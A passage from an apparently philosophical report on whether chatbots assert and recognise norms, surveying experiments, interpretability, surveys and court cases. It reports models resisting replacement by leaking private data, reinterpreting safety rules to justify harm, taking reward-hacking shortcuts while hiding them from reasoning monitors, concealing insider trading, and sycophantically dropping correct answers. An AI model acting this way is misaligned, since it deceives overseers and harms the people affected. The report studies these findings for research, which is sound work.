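Models also struggle to stay consistent over longer conversations. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) reports that, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models performed 39% worse on average over several turns than in a single turn. Models that had made a wrong assumption often kept to it after later messages contradicted it. The paper proposes a separate program that maps which claims depend on which and checks whether each new reply rests on claims still in good standing. This would give the model an external scorekeeper.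 If it worked, the combined system might keep score even though the network alone did not, and critics would have to say whether premise (3) was about the network or the whole chatbot.

### Whether one rule governs "likely"

Some findings concern the rule for a word rather than a norm of assertion. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, reports that models and people largely agree about extreme terms such as "impossible" but diverge on hedges. For example, a model might use "likely" for a probability of 80%, while a human reader takes it to mean about 65%. The models' probability estimates also shifted when the researchers changed "he" to "she" in a prompt, or English to Chinese.

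People don't agree on an exact number for "likely", so the difference between models and their readers doesn't by itself show that they use different rules. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects earlier studies of human usage. The average for "likely" was 72% in a 1967 study. In one from 1982, the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%, so using the word for 80% would not have been unusual in that group.

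So the rule for "likely" is probably looser, like the rule for "tall". It forbids calling a 5% chance likely and makes "very likely" stronger than "likely", but it lets speakers differ over a wide range of probabilities. Kejriwal's example is consistent with one such rule governing both uses. A doctor who misjudges a risk because a chatbot called it "likely" still has a practical problem, as she would with a colleague who used the word more sparingly than she does.

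*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports earlier research finding that the number a model attaches to a word like "likely" depends on whether the model itself believes the statement, and that this bias is much larger than in people. Suppose Tom says Barcelona is likely to be the capital of Spain. To report how confident Tom is, a listener has to set aside her own opinion about Spain's capital. If a model's number for "likely" drops because the model believes the claim is false, it is mixing up Tom's commitments with its own. This is a failure to keep score of another speaker's commitments, even if the model's rule for "likely" is the ordinary one.

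### Norms and other regularities

It is not obvious that norms play any part when models apologise, hedge or agree. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) offers a way to find out, adapted from research on animals, that makes no assumptions about what goes on inside the agents. If every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same waterhole, the landscape explains the regularity and there is no norm. A regularity is socially maintained only if individuals keep to it because of how others react. For that, they must be able to affect one another, act as if something is at stake for them, and have some means of rewarding or punishing one another.

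On their definition, a socially maintained behaviour is a norm only if similar groups could have settled on a different one, as countries have with the side of the road they drive on. Trading firms compete to react to prices a few milliseconds sooner than their rivals, and each firm's speed costs the others money. Their speed is still not a norm, because this competition pushes every such market towards the highest speed that technology allows.

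Anagnou and Salge apply this to an experiment in which 24 language-model agents repeatedly paired up and each chose one of ten names. Paired agents gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The population came to share a name, which varied from run to run, so the convention counts as a norm. However, the experimenters had given the agents a stake in matching by telling them to maximise their points. A later study, partly based on simulation, found that sufficiently large populations always settled on the same word. In such populations the convention doesn't count as a norm, because the outcome is fixed in advance.

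Anagnou and Salge reach a different verdict on models that abandon a right answer after reading that several other participants all gave the same wrong one. They call this an emulated regularity. People maintained the habit of conforming among themselves, and the model reproduces it because it learned from their writing. The other "participants" are only lines of text, which can't reward or punish anybody. Giving in when a user asks "Are you sure?" looks much the same, since the user can rarely do anything to the chatbot that would matter to it. Anagnou and Salge accept that fine-tuning is a kind of social maintenance, but the developers supply the stake, and the rewards stop once the model is in use.

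The waterhole comparison would therefore be unfair to chatbots, because their conformity has a social origin. They are more like Sellars's beginner, who conforms because her parents trained her, although she, unlike them, still has her trainers there to correct her. But Anagnou and Salge designed their tests to work without assumptions about psychology, so a regularity could pass all of them even if no member of the group recognised it as a norm. The tests can establish that a group has a norm, but not that premise (3) is false.

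Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, come closer to testing recognition. They placed a newcomer, a small Gemma model, among other models that debated difficult exam questions. The group enforced an arbitrary norm, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", and answered "No response." when the newcomer broke it. Nobody told the newcomer the norm, but following it gave access to the others' reasoning, which led to better answers. The newcomer rarely learned the norm from a record of the last ten debates, and using a much stronger model made little difference. Adding a component that inferred the norm and edited the newcomer's messages helped a good deal.

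The researchers then gave individual members of the group habits that nobody enforced. In one debate the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the component's description of the norm also listed a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish" as requirements, though these were only habits. Models that followed the norm better also copied more of the habits. Wynn and colleagues next limited the newcomer to 200 words and introduced habits that took many words, such as opening with a sonnet. The models did not become more selective in what they copied, and both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply. The word limit may have caused part of the fall, but the fall was largest for the models that had copied the most.

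Preschool children also copy pointless actions, apparently because they take them for norms, but they copy fewer when copying puts them at a disadvantage. A defender of the four-step argument needs a kind of recognition that small children have and language models lack. A promising candidate is the ability to tell what a group enforces from what its members happen to do. But this ability is still far removed from the rules of a language. Children's words have meaning before they reach preschool, and models learned English from trillions of words, not ten debates. An adult at an unfamiliar religious service might also mistake her neighbour's cough for part of the service and copy it.

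### What behaviour can show about recognition

Successes and failures in these experiments differ in strength as evidence. When a model accepts the Moorean sentence from someone reading aloud but rejects it from someone asserting it, memory for the words can't explain the difference. Each variation that a model handles correctly rules out another simple explanation. Block's conversation machine shows that no finite number of variations can rule out every alternative to recognising the norm, but the same is true of tests on people.

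Failures are harder to interpret, because a speaker can recognise a norm and still break it. A junior employee who agrees with her manager's false claim may know that she shouldn't. Something similar could be true of a model that training has made too quick to agree. The study of retraction gives this some support, since the models could often identify the answers they failed to retract as wrong. But a model could know that an answer is wrong without recognising that it ought to withdraw it, and the study's results are consistent with that.

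Behaviour is most informative where a rule and a rival explanation predict different things, as when one reason for a claim is removed but another remains. The open models did badly on several tests of this kind, though larger models may do better. Even perfect results would not persuade Fenoglio. But if recognition is partly a matter of what a speaker can do, the results are evidence against the claim that models have no sensitivity to norms at all. They also show that in many models this sensitivity is inconsistent, and that a user can easily override it by insisting.

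## Evidence from training and from inside the models

Two speakers could behave alike in every conversation for very different reasons. Ned Block made this point by imagining a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. The machine would tell a tourist that Madrid is the capital of Spain, reject Moore's odd sentence about the rain and retract its mistakes, but it would do all this by looking up its replies in a list. If recognising a rule involves something that goes on in the speaker, then good behaviour doesn't guarantee that the speaker recognises the rule.

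The usual reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine. Even if only ten words could sensibly follow each word of a conversation, there would be 10⁸⁰ conversations of 80 words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. So anything that converses well must produce its replies in a way that needs less storage. Block can accept this, because he needed only the possibility of the machine. His example shows that behaviour is not the same as recognition, and the reply shows that behaviour can still be good evidence of it. A language model is far too small to store every conversation it can have, but we can't infer from this how it produces its replies.

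John Searle's 1980 Chinese room argument is aimed at a system that does work out its replies. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room with English instructions for matching Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and by following the instructions he passes back replies as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. A computer running the same instructions as a program does nothing more than he does, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

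The main reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the instructions and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his brain would then support two speakers, and that the English speaker's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence about what the Chinese speaker understands. Further progress is hard because both sides rely on intuitions about a case unlike any we have met.

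In the Chinese room, Searle reads, understands and obeys rules, but they are rules for matching shapes, not the rules of Chinese. So finding rules inside a system doesn't show that it recognises the rules of a language.

### Raters as trainers

According to Sellars, a rule governs a beginner's speech if the speech follows a pattern because trainers who know the rule encouraged it. Pre-training doesn't meet this condition, because it rewards predicting the next word whether or not the writer used that word correctly. The network picks up the rules of English only because most writers followed them.

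Human raters come closer, because they know that nobody should invent quotations from an essay and may prefer replies without invented quotations. When developers then adjust the weights towards these replies, they enforce the rule in Sellars's sense. The correction may still not be a sanction in Butlin and Viebahn's sense, since that would have to harm the network's interests, and the network may have none.

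The rule that raters enforce is less clear. Suppose a model praises an essay it has not received, and a rater who can't check prefers its warm reply to an honest refusal. She may think she is rewarding helpful honesty when she is rewarding only the appearance of it. Parents make the same mistake with a child who lies well, but they live with the child and often discover the truth later, whereas a rater may see an exchange only once.

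Sellars's condition concerns causes, so researchers could investigate it by asking whether a kind of reply would have become rarer in training if it had broken the rule but still pleased the raters. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning (training by reward). Such measurements might show whether a model apologises for errors because raters valued accuracy or because they liked apologies. Even if accuracy turned out to be the cause, the model would only be in the position of Sellars's beginner.

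### Training on the reasons for a rule

Some developers now include written rules in training. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list of standalone principles it had used for its Claude models with a long constitution that explains the reasons behind its principles. Claude uses the constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible replies, and Anthropic can train later versions on the results. Stated rules are therefore among the causes of what training rewards, which fits Sellars's account better than relying on raters' unguided preferences. But an earlier version of the model now does part of the training, and if it doesn't recognise the rules, it only passes on the recognition of the people who wrote them, as a printed marking scheme would.

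*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) includes a norm of assertion: "Claude should only sincerely assert things it believes to be true." This is a norm of belief, which is weaker than Williamson's norm of knowledge, though Claude must also not convey more confidence than it has. The norm doesn't cover what the document calls performative assertions, which both parties know don't express the speaker's own views. For example, Claude can write a persuasive essay at a user's request without lying. In this report's terminology, performative assertions are not assertions and belong with Robin's reading from the worksheet.

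Writing down a norm is easy, but training on it may have unintended effects. Askell and colleagues expect unexplained rules to generalise badly. They suggest that if Claude learned to always recommend professional help with emotional topics, even when this didn't serve the person, it might also learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. They want Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out the rules for itself. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour may not match the document that sets out its norms.

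An experiment with cheese preferences gives the clearest evidence that stated reasons make a difference. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wanted to teach a small Llama model to value affordable things, but gave it only conversations that expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Those preferences also fit a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. As in the problem of plus and quus, the examples don't determine how to go on.

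Before this fine-tuning, the researchers trained two copies of the model on different documents. One set attributed the cheese preferences to affordability, and the other to attachment to America. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the second favoured pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

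The examples were identical, so the reasons must have affected how each model generalised from them. But this doesn't show that either model treated affordability as a reason. The documents may have taught each model to predict what a certain kind of assistant would say, and the conversations may have taught it that it was that kind of assistant. A harder test would change a fact that the reason depends on. If Brie became cheaper than cream cheese, a model that treated affordability as a reason should switch to Brie, while one that had only learned a character's tastes might not.

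Li and colleagues also tested more serious behaviour. They gave models the role of a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and can prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking private information. Training on explanatory documents and then on examples of good conduct reduced the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the examples alone reduced it nearly as much.

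They then compared three versions of the same five rules: the rules alone, the rules with explanations, and the rules with detailed subrules of the same total length. Both additions improved behaviour. The older Qwen model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. Wittgenstein noticed that someone can make almost any conduct accord with a rule by interpreting the rule suitably. Explanations leave less room for convenient interpretations, but subrules do too. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether explanations helped because the model recognised the point of the rules or because it had more text about how to apply them.

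Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports similar effects in Claude. Training on examples in which the model resisted temptation only reduced misconduct in test scenarios from 22% to 15%, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. When the researchers rewrote the responses to include deliberation about values, the rate fell to 3%. They achieved the same improvement with a much smaller set of conversations in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice.

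This last result is hard to explain as imitation of the examples, because advising someone else is a different task from resisting temptation. A person who recognises a norm applies it to other people and to herself, as a Brandomian scorekeeper must, so we would expect recognition to produce this transfer from advice to conduct. But a model that had only acquired a general picture of an admirable assistant might show the same transfer, and these experiments don't rule that out.

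Training can also directly reward agreement between rules and conduct. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), a model stated principles, such as how it would treat certain requests, and training rewarded consistency between these principles and its responses. The training used 756 examples from eight categories of request, and consistency also improved in two categories that the researchers had held back. The researchers could improve consistency by training the model's behaviour, its stated principles, or both. Changing a principle to fit one's behaviour makes the two consistent, but it is a poor way of following the principle.

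### A code that nobody taught

A language can also develop without stated rules or human examples. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained pairs of small networks on a cooperative game. Each network has one of three possible private states, which it sees only at the start. At each of ten steps, both networks must act correctly on both states, so they need to communicate. They can send any of six tokens or stay silent. The networks start without a language, and their training reward depends on how well they play, with a small penalty for speaking in some conditions.

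With messages, networks acted correctly on their partner's state 91% of the time, up from 33%, the chance rate. The reward didn't specify which token should stand for which state, and no two of the ten pairs arrived at the same code. When the researchers combined networks from different pairs, messages gave almost no benefit on average and made performance worse in 51 of 90 combinations, because the receiver often took a token to indicate the wrong state.

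These codes are arbitrary in the way Lewis thought conventions are, but nothing suggests that the networks have the beliefs about one another that he required. The codes also don't satisfy Sellars's condition, because no trainer knew the code before it existed. If the tokens mean something anyway, then either content doesn't need rules or rules don't need anyone to recognize them, and the four-step argument fails.

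A normativist can answer that the tokens carry information without having meaning, as tree rings carry information about a tree's age. The mismatched pairs give this answer some support. A receiver trained with one partner acts wrongly on a token from another, but it seems arbitrary to say which network has used the token incorrectly. "Madrid" doesn't raise this difficulty, because a community used the word before any model did. Language models therefore have an advantage over Wu and Xiao's networks with respect to content, but much of it comes from people who recognise the rules. Successful coordination alone can't show that a model recognises them too.

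### A network that adds

A rule inside a network is easiest to find when the task is simple enough for researchers to work out how the network does it. One such task is modular addition, which is addition on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 68 + 57 is 12, because 125 is 12 hours more than a full turn. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition and recovered the procedure the models had learned.

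The network turns addition into rotation. It uses several angles, each of the form w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. For each w, the procedure, which *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also sets out, has three steps:

1. Represent the numbers a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. Combine them to get the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
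3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)).

The network adds up the scores for the different values of w and picks the answer with the highest total.

For 68 + 57 with k = 1, each hour is about 3.19 degrees. The two numbers become angles of 216.6 and 181.6 degrees, which add up to 398.2 degrees, or a full turn plus 38.2 degrees. That is the position of hour 12, so 12 scores cos(0), or 1. Its neighbour 13 scores 0.998, so the two are easy to confuse. With k = 20, neighbouring hours are 63.7 degrees apart, so 13 scores only 0.44 while 12 still scores 1. Combining several angles picks out the right answer clearly.

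Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by examining the weights and by removing parts of the calculation. They also found that the network first memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on others. The general procedure formed gradually, and training later removed the memorised answers. The sudden improvement on new sums came during this removal, but *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that the components responsible had appeared earlier.

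Knowing the procedure a network uses is much better evidence than a list of its correct answers. *Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of a visitor who is quiet in a cemetery. She may seem to be following a rule of reverence, but she may just have a sore throat. Looking inside the network is like examining her throat, because both are ways to check what causes the behavior. If the network gave the clock sum in most cases and 5 in a few, some part of it would have to produce the exceptions, and researchers could look for that part.

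The network is a partial reply to Barman and colleagues, since finite examples led it to a procedure that gives correct answers beyond them. The reply is only partial because clock addition has just 12,769 sums, so someone could check them all, whereas ordinary addition has infinitely many.

We can't tell from the recovered procedure which outputs are errors, however. Halfway through training, the network contains both memorised answers and a partly formed procedure for rotation, and it gets many new sums wrong. We could say that it is trying to add and the memorised answers interfere, or that it is correctly computing a more complicated function that agrees with addition on the training examples. Nothing in its weights at that point makes the first description the right one, and researchers call the memorised part noise because they set the network the task of addition.

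A defender of the mechanism who points out that training eventually favoured rotation is using the history of training to determine the standard, as Sellars did, and no longer relying on the mechanism alone. The mechanism also doesn't determine what the tokens stand for. The same calculation could locate a seat on a 113-seat Ferris wheel after two turns, and a wrong seat number would then be a mistake about seats.

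We can also describe a procedure accurately in more than one way. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions earlier work that found a different kind of algorithm in networks without attention layers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) instead looks for what apparently different solutions have in common. Whether two networks follow the same rule may therefore depend on how much detail we ignore, and we can't learn from the weights how much to ignore.

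*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) uses Wittgenstein to argue more broadly that interpreting a network can never reveal the rule for applying a word, because this rule exists only in use. That seems right if the rule is a standard of correctness. But it is too pessimistic if it means that we can't discover how a network will treat new cases, since researchers have done that for modular addition. It is far harder to trace how a language model, or a human brain, uses the word "capital".

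### Directions that track truth

Errors would be easier to identify if a network's output contradicted its internal representations. A model that represents Madrid as Spain's capital but outputs "Barcelona" seems to have made a mistake by the standard of its own representations. Researchers have therefore looked for internal states that distinguish truths from falsehoods.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did this in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), using Llama models and simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in. They recorded the vectors that the network produced for true and false statements. The simplest of their methods then defines a direction by subtraction:

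truth direction = average vector for truths − average vector for falsehoods

If the vector for a new statement lies far enough along this direction, the method classifies the statement as true. Directions found using one topic often worked on others. The researchers could also make the network treat a false statement as true, or a true one as false, by altering its internal state along the direction while it judged the statement. This shows that the network used the information the direction represents.

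Such a method can easily mislead. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two earlier kinds of probe, which are small classifiers that read a network's vectors. The probes could do well on plain statements but fail when the researchers added "not". Negating a statement should reverse the output of a probe that tracks truth. If the output stays the same, the probe may be detecting some feature that usually accompanies truth in the training examples, such as how familiar the statement sounds.

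In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating an internal state as something like a belief:

- *Accuracy*: it usually matches the facts in areas where the model should be well informed.
- *Coherence*: it fits with related states, so that a model doesn't represent both a claim and its negation as probable.
- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way across different subjects.
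- *Use*: the model relies on it in producing its outputs.

The probes that failed on negation did badly on coherence, while Marks and Tegmark's intervention is evidence of use. Meeting all four criteria would support the case for chatbot assertion, because a norm such as "assert only what you believe" can't apply to a system without beliefs. But it wouldn't be enough to show that a model asserts anything, since people believe many things they never tell anyone.

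*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* connects internal states of this kind with the norm of retraction. Its models were especially unlikely to retract a wrong answer if their internal states indicated that they took it to be true. Altering those states changed the rate of retraction, and making a model internally doubtful of its answer led it to check and withdraw the answer more often. This makes some failures to retract look less like indifference to the norm and more like misplaced confidence, since a person who wrongly thinks she is right doesn't knowingly break the norm.

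Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), trained probes on the internal states of a large Llama model to detect deception rather than falsehood. They tested the probes on scenarios including one where the model concealed insider trading. With the threshold set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, their probe caught at least 95% of the deceptive responses. Because honest mistakes can also be false, detecting deception comes closer than detecting falsehood to showing whether a speaker has broken a norm of assertion.

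### What it would be to represent a norm

An internal representation of a norm of assertion would have to change with what a speaker may say, even where the truth of the sentence stays the same. A truth direction can separate "Madrid is the capital of Spain" from "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", but it can't separate a liar who says the false sentence from a sound engineer who says it to test a microphone. It also can't separate a guide who knows that the capital is Madrid from a tourist who is guessing, although the tourist breaks Williamson's norm by asserting it.

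Even that might not be enough, because a network with a state that indicates deception may represent a fact about a reply without treating the reply as something to avoid or correct. A con artist, for example, keeps track of which of his claims are lies and uses this knowledge to lie better. Storing the sentence "Assert only what you believe" wouldn't help either, because of the regress that Brandom describes.

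A better candidate is a process that checks what a speaker has done against a standard and leads the speaker to correct failures. Wu and Xiao found a simple version in their networks. In one condition, each network received an echo of its previous message, and the channel sometimes replaced the message with a random token. When the researchers forced a mismatch between the intended message and the echo, the network became 23 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step. The extra message also helped the network's partner act correctly.

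The response was fairly specific, since networks that received an echo with the same statistical properties from a different episode did not develop it. It also weakened when a correction was less useful. A mismatch at the first step after the start raised the probability of speaking by 36 points, but a mismatch two steps later, when the partner usually knew the relevant state, raised it by only 3. A reflex to unexpected tokens would not obviously vary in this way.

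Wu and Xiao could read the intended token from a network's internal state with perfect accuracy, but the transmitted token only about 75% of the time. They take this to show that the state encodes an intention. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the network computes the state before the channel replaces any tokens, so the state could not have contained the replacement. The network's later response to the echo is better evidence that it keeps track of what it was going to send.

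This comparison uses the network's own intended message as the standard. A network can therefore detect something like a slip of the tongue, as when someone hears herself say "rats" and corrects it to "cats". But it can't detect that the intended token was the wrong one for its state. Someone who thinks "arcane" means ancient makes this second kind of mistake. She says the word she intended, and she can discover the mistake only by comparing her use with a standard outside herself.

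If a language model represented the norm of assertion, it would probably use the same representation when speaking and when judging what others say. Many of the models that judged Robin's remarks behaved differently as speaker and as listener, which suggests that they did not use a single representation for both. Researchers could look for an internal state that changes when a claim's permissibility changes but its truth does not, and then alter that state to see whether the model corrects itself and challenges others. A positive result would be strong evidence against premise (3) on any view that treats recognition of the norm as something inside the speaker. Fenoglio would still ask whether anyone could rightly hold the model to the norm.

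### Reasons that models write down

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often mentions rules. Researchers can't assume that it reflects the reasoning that drives the model's behaviour, although *Claude's Constitution* says that it should.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a test of whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Researchers put hints about the answer into questions and looked at cases where a model used the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

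Training can make this worse, as Google discovered by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without properly doing the task, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The run was small and not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026).

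During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became roughly four times as common, rising from about 11 to about 46 for every 100 shortcuts taken at the start. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

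Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was learning not to take shortcuts. The developers meant to enforce that rule, but training enforced something closer to a rule against mentioning shortcuts. The same problem arises when a rater can't check an essay, but here researchers could measure it. Training can reward or punish a stated reason like any other output, so the reason may conform to one rule while the rest of the model's behaviour conforms to another.

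Penalties that don't target the reasoning may also make it misleading. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to exploit flaws in their tasks. When the researchers added a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the models still exploited the flaws but wrote as if they were solving the problem. The original model would presumably have written about solving the problem, so the penalty may have preserved its style of reasoning while the trained models' conduct changed.

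Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. At the start of Google's run, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts, so a reader would have learned a great deal about its behaviour. Reasoning is better evidence when training has not rewarded or punished its content, and when changing a stated step changes the answer. People's explanations of their own conduct are often unreliable too, though we usually know less about the pressures that produced them.

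We can't tell from the figures from Google's run whether the model recognised the rule it was breaking when it took silent shortcuts. A penalty on certain words can make them rarer without any such knowledge, so we should expect the same figures in either case. A child who hides a broken vase usually knows that she shouldn't have been playing near it. Comparing the model to her would be more convincing if the model hid its shortcuts only from those who would object, and admitted them to someone who had permitted them.

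## How listeners and courts treat what chatbots say

On a social-standing criterion, a speaker asserts something only if others hold it to commitments and are entitled to do so. Researchers can study whether people hold machines to commitments by asking them whether a machine has lied and whether it deserves blame. Courts have to decide who is responsible for a chatbot's false statements.

### Asking people whether a robot lied

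Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, gave 333 people in the United States a short story about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. Ken knows that Mary, the manager, doesn't want to be disturbed while she does her paperwork. When a guest asks to speak to her, Ken replies that she is not in the hotel, though he thinks she is in her office. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot. Mary was in her office in one version of the story and had just gone out in the other, which made Ken's reply true by accident.

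| Ken | His reply | "He lied" | "He intended to deceive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | False | 92% | 83% |
| Robot | False | 92% | 85% |
| Human | Accidentally true | 75% | 97% |
| Robot | Accidentally true | 64% | 78% |

The percentages for intention follow from the regression that Kneer reports. The gap between 75% and 64% was not statistically significant, but with only 143 people in those two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how much blame Ken deserved. The robot and the human received almost the same ratings, and both received less blame when the reply turned out to be true.

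On a common view, lying means asserting something one disbelieves, so people who say that the robot lied seem to imply that it asserted something. Most of them called its reply a lie even when it was accidentally true. A true reply doesn't break a norm of truth, so they apparently held the robot to a norm of belief.

But the story assumes much of what philosophers dispute. Participants were told that the robot "knows" Mary's habits, "thinks" she is in her office and can make its own decisions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the ordinary concept of lying doesn't exclude machines, but it is no evidence that any existing chatbot has the beliefs attributed to the robot. Kneer accepts that robots may lack intentions on demanding philosophical accounts, but he thinks this matters little in practice because people's ordinary views determine how they treat robots.

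The blame ratings are also limited because participants could blame only Ken, not the hotel or the robot's maker. Someone who would mainly blame the company might still give the robot a high rating if it was the only candidate. Kneer worries that blaming machines could let people off too lightly, and mentions earlier experiments in which people who acted through a machine received less blame.

People also credit machines with less in some activities than in others. Kneer describes another study in which participants accepted a machine's painting as art but denied that the machine had wanted to make one. This is close to the view that a chatbot's sentence can have content even if the chatbot has asserted nothing.

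### More recent surveys

A 2024 study led by Andres Rosero compared three kinds of robot deception: lying about something other than the robot itself, hiding an ability, and pretending to have one. Participants regarded all three as deceptive, but on average they approved only of the lie, which 58% thought justified (Cyprus Mail, *If robots could lie would we be okay with it*, 2024). That lie spared someone pain (Brewer Gillham, *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, 2024). People make similar exceptions for one another's white lies, so the participants may have applied their usual norms of honesty. Only some of these norms concern assertion, however, because a robot can hide an ability without using words, and people can object to this even if they don't think it has told them anything.

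What people attribute to a machine also depends on how it is introduced to them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four video conditions, then asked which mental capacities language models have. The answers varied with how the videos presented the models, and a follow-up with new participants replicated the effect. If a short video can change people's views about whether models have minds, those views partly reflect how models are marketed. The same may be true of their views about whether models make assertions, though the researchers did not ask about that.

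Kneer now leads a research project on the norms that people apply to conversations with AI. HERA's *NIHAI* lists studies that compare norms of assertion for chatbots and for human speakers, but the papers are still in preparation. In related work from the project, Kneer and Viehoff found in 2025 that people apply different moral standards to AI and to humans. When fairness conflicted with the greatest overall benefit, participants more often wanted an AI system than a human to put fairness first. People might likewise hold chatbots to a different norm of assertion, for example by requiring knowledge where they would accept sincere belief from a friend. Such a finding would show that people hold chatbots to *some* norm, but it would cast doubt on the idea that they think of chatbots as ordinary speakers.

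### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The reply indicated that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but did not get the refund.

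In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

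Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading representation, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. None of this requires the chatbot to have asserted anything. The airline could have been liable if an employee had asserted the same wrong advice by telephone, or if the advice had been on an ordinary web page, which would have asserted nothing. So we can't tell from the airline's liability whether its chatbot was more like the employee or the page.

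The decision presupposes that the chatbot's words had content, because only a representation with content can be untrue. It also concerns what a reader is entitled to believe. Air Canada pointed out that the correct information was elsewhere on its site, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. In scorekeeping terms, Moffatt was entitled to rely on the answer, the airline had to defend it, and the chatbot had no commitments or entitlements of its own.

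The Air Canada case is weak evidence about language models in particular. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may have written the misleading sentence in advance, in which case the chatbot only delivered it for the airline.

### A false accusation and a sceptical reader

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that an American gun-rights foundation had brought against a state attorney general. When he pasted in passages from the complaint, the summary was accurate. When he supplied a link instead, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't read the document. After several more attempts, it produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl established within an hour and a half that this was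 false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, 2025). Walters had admitted that he suffered no damage, and he had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. The court also held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output to communicate "actual facts". ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it had no access to the internet, OpenAI's terms of use warned of errors, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up.

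OpenAI had also made broader arguments. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company suggested that ChatGPT's outputs can never really be factual assertions because they are "probabilistic". But weather forecasts also come from probabilistic calculations, and listeners rightly take them as information about tomorrow's weather. OpenAI also described ChatGPT as a private drafting tool whose users are responsible for the text. That fits a user who signs a letter ChatGPT drafted. But Riehl wanted to find out what was in a lawsuit, and it would be strange to say that he accused Walters of embezzlement by asking.

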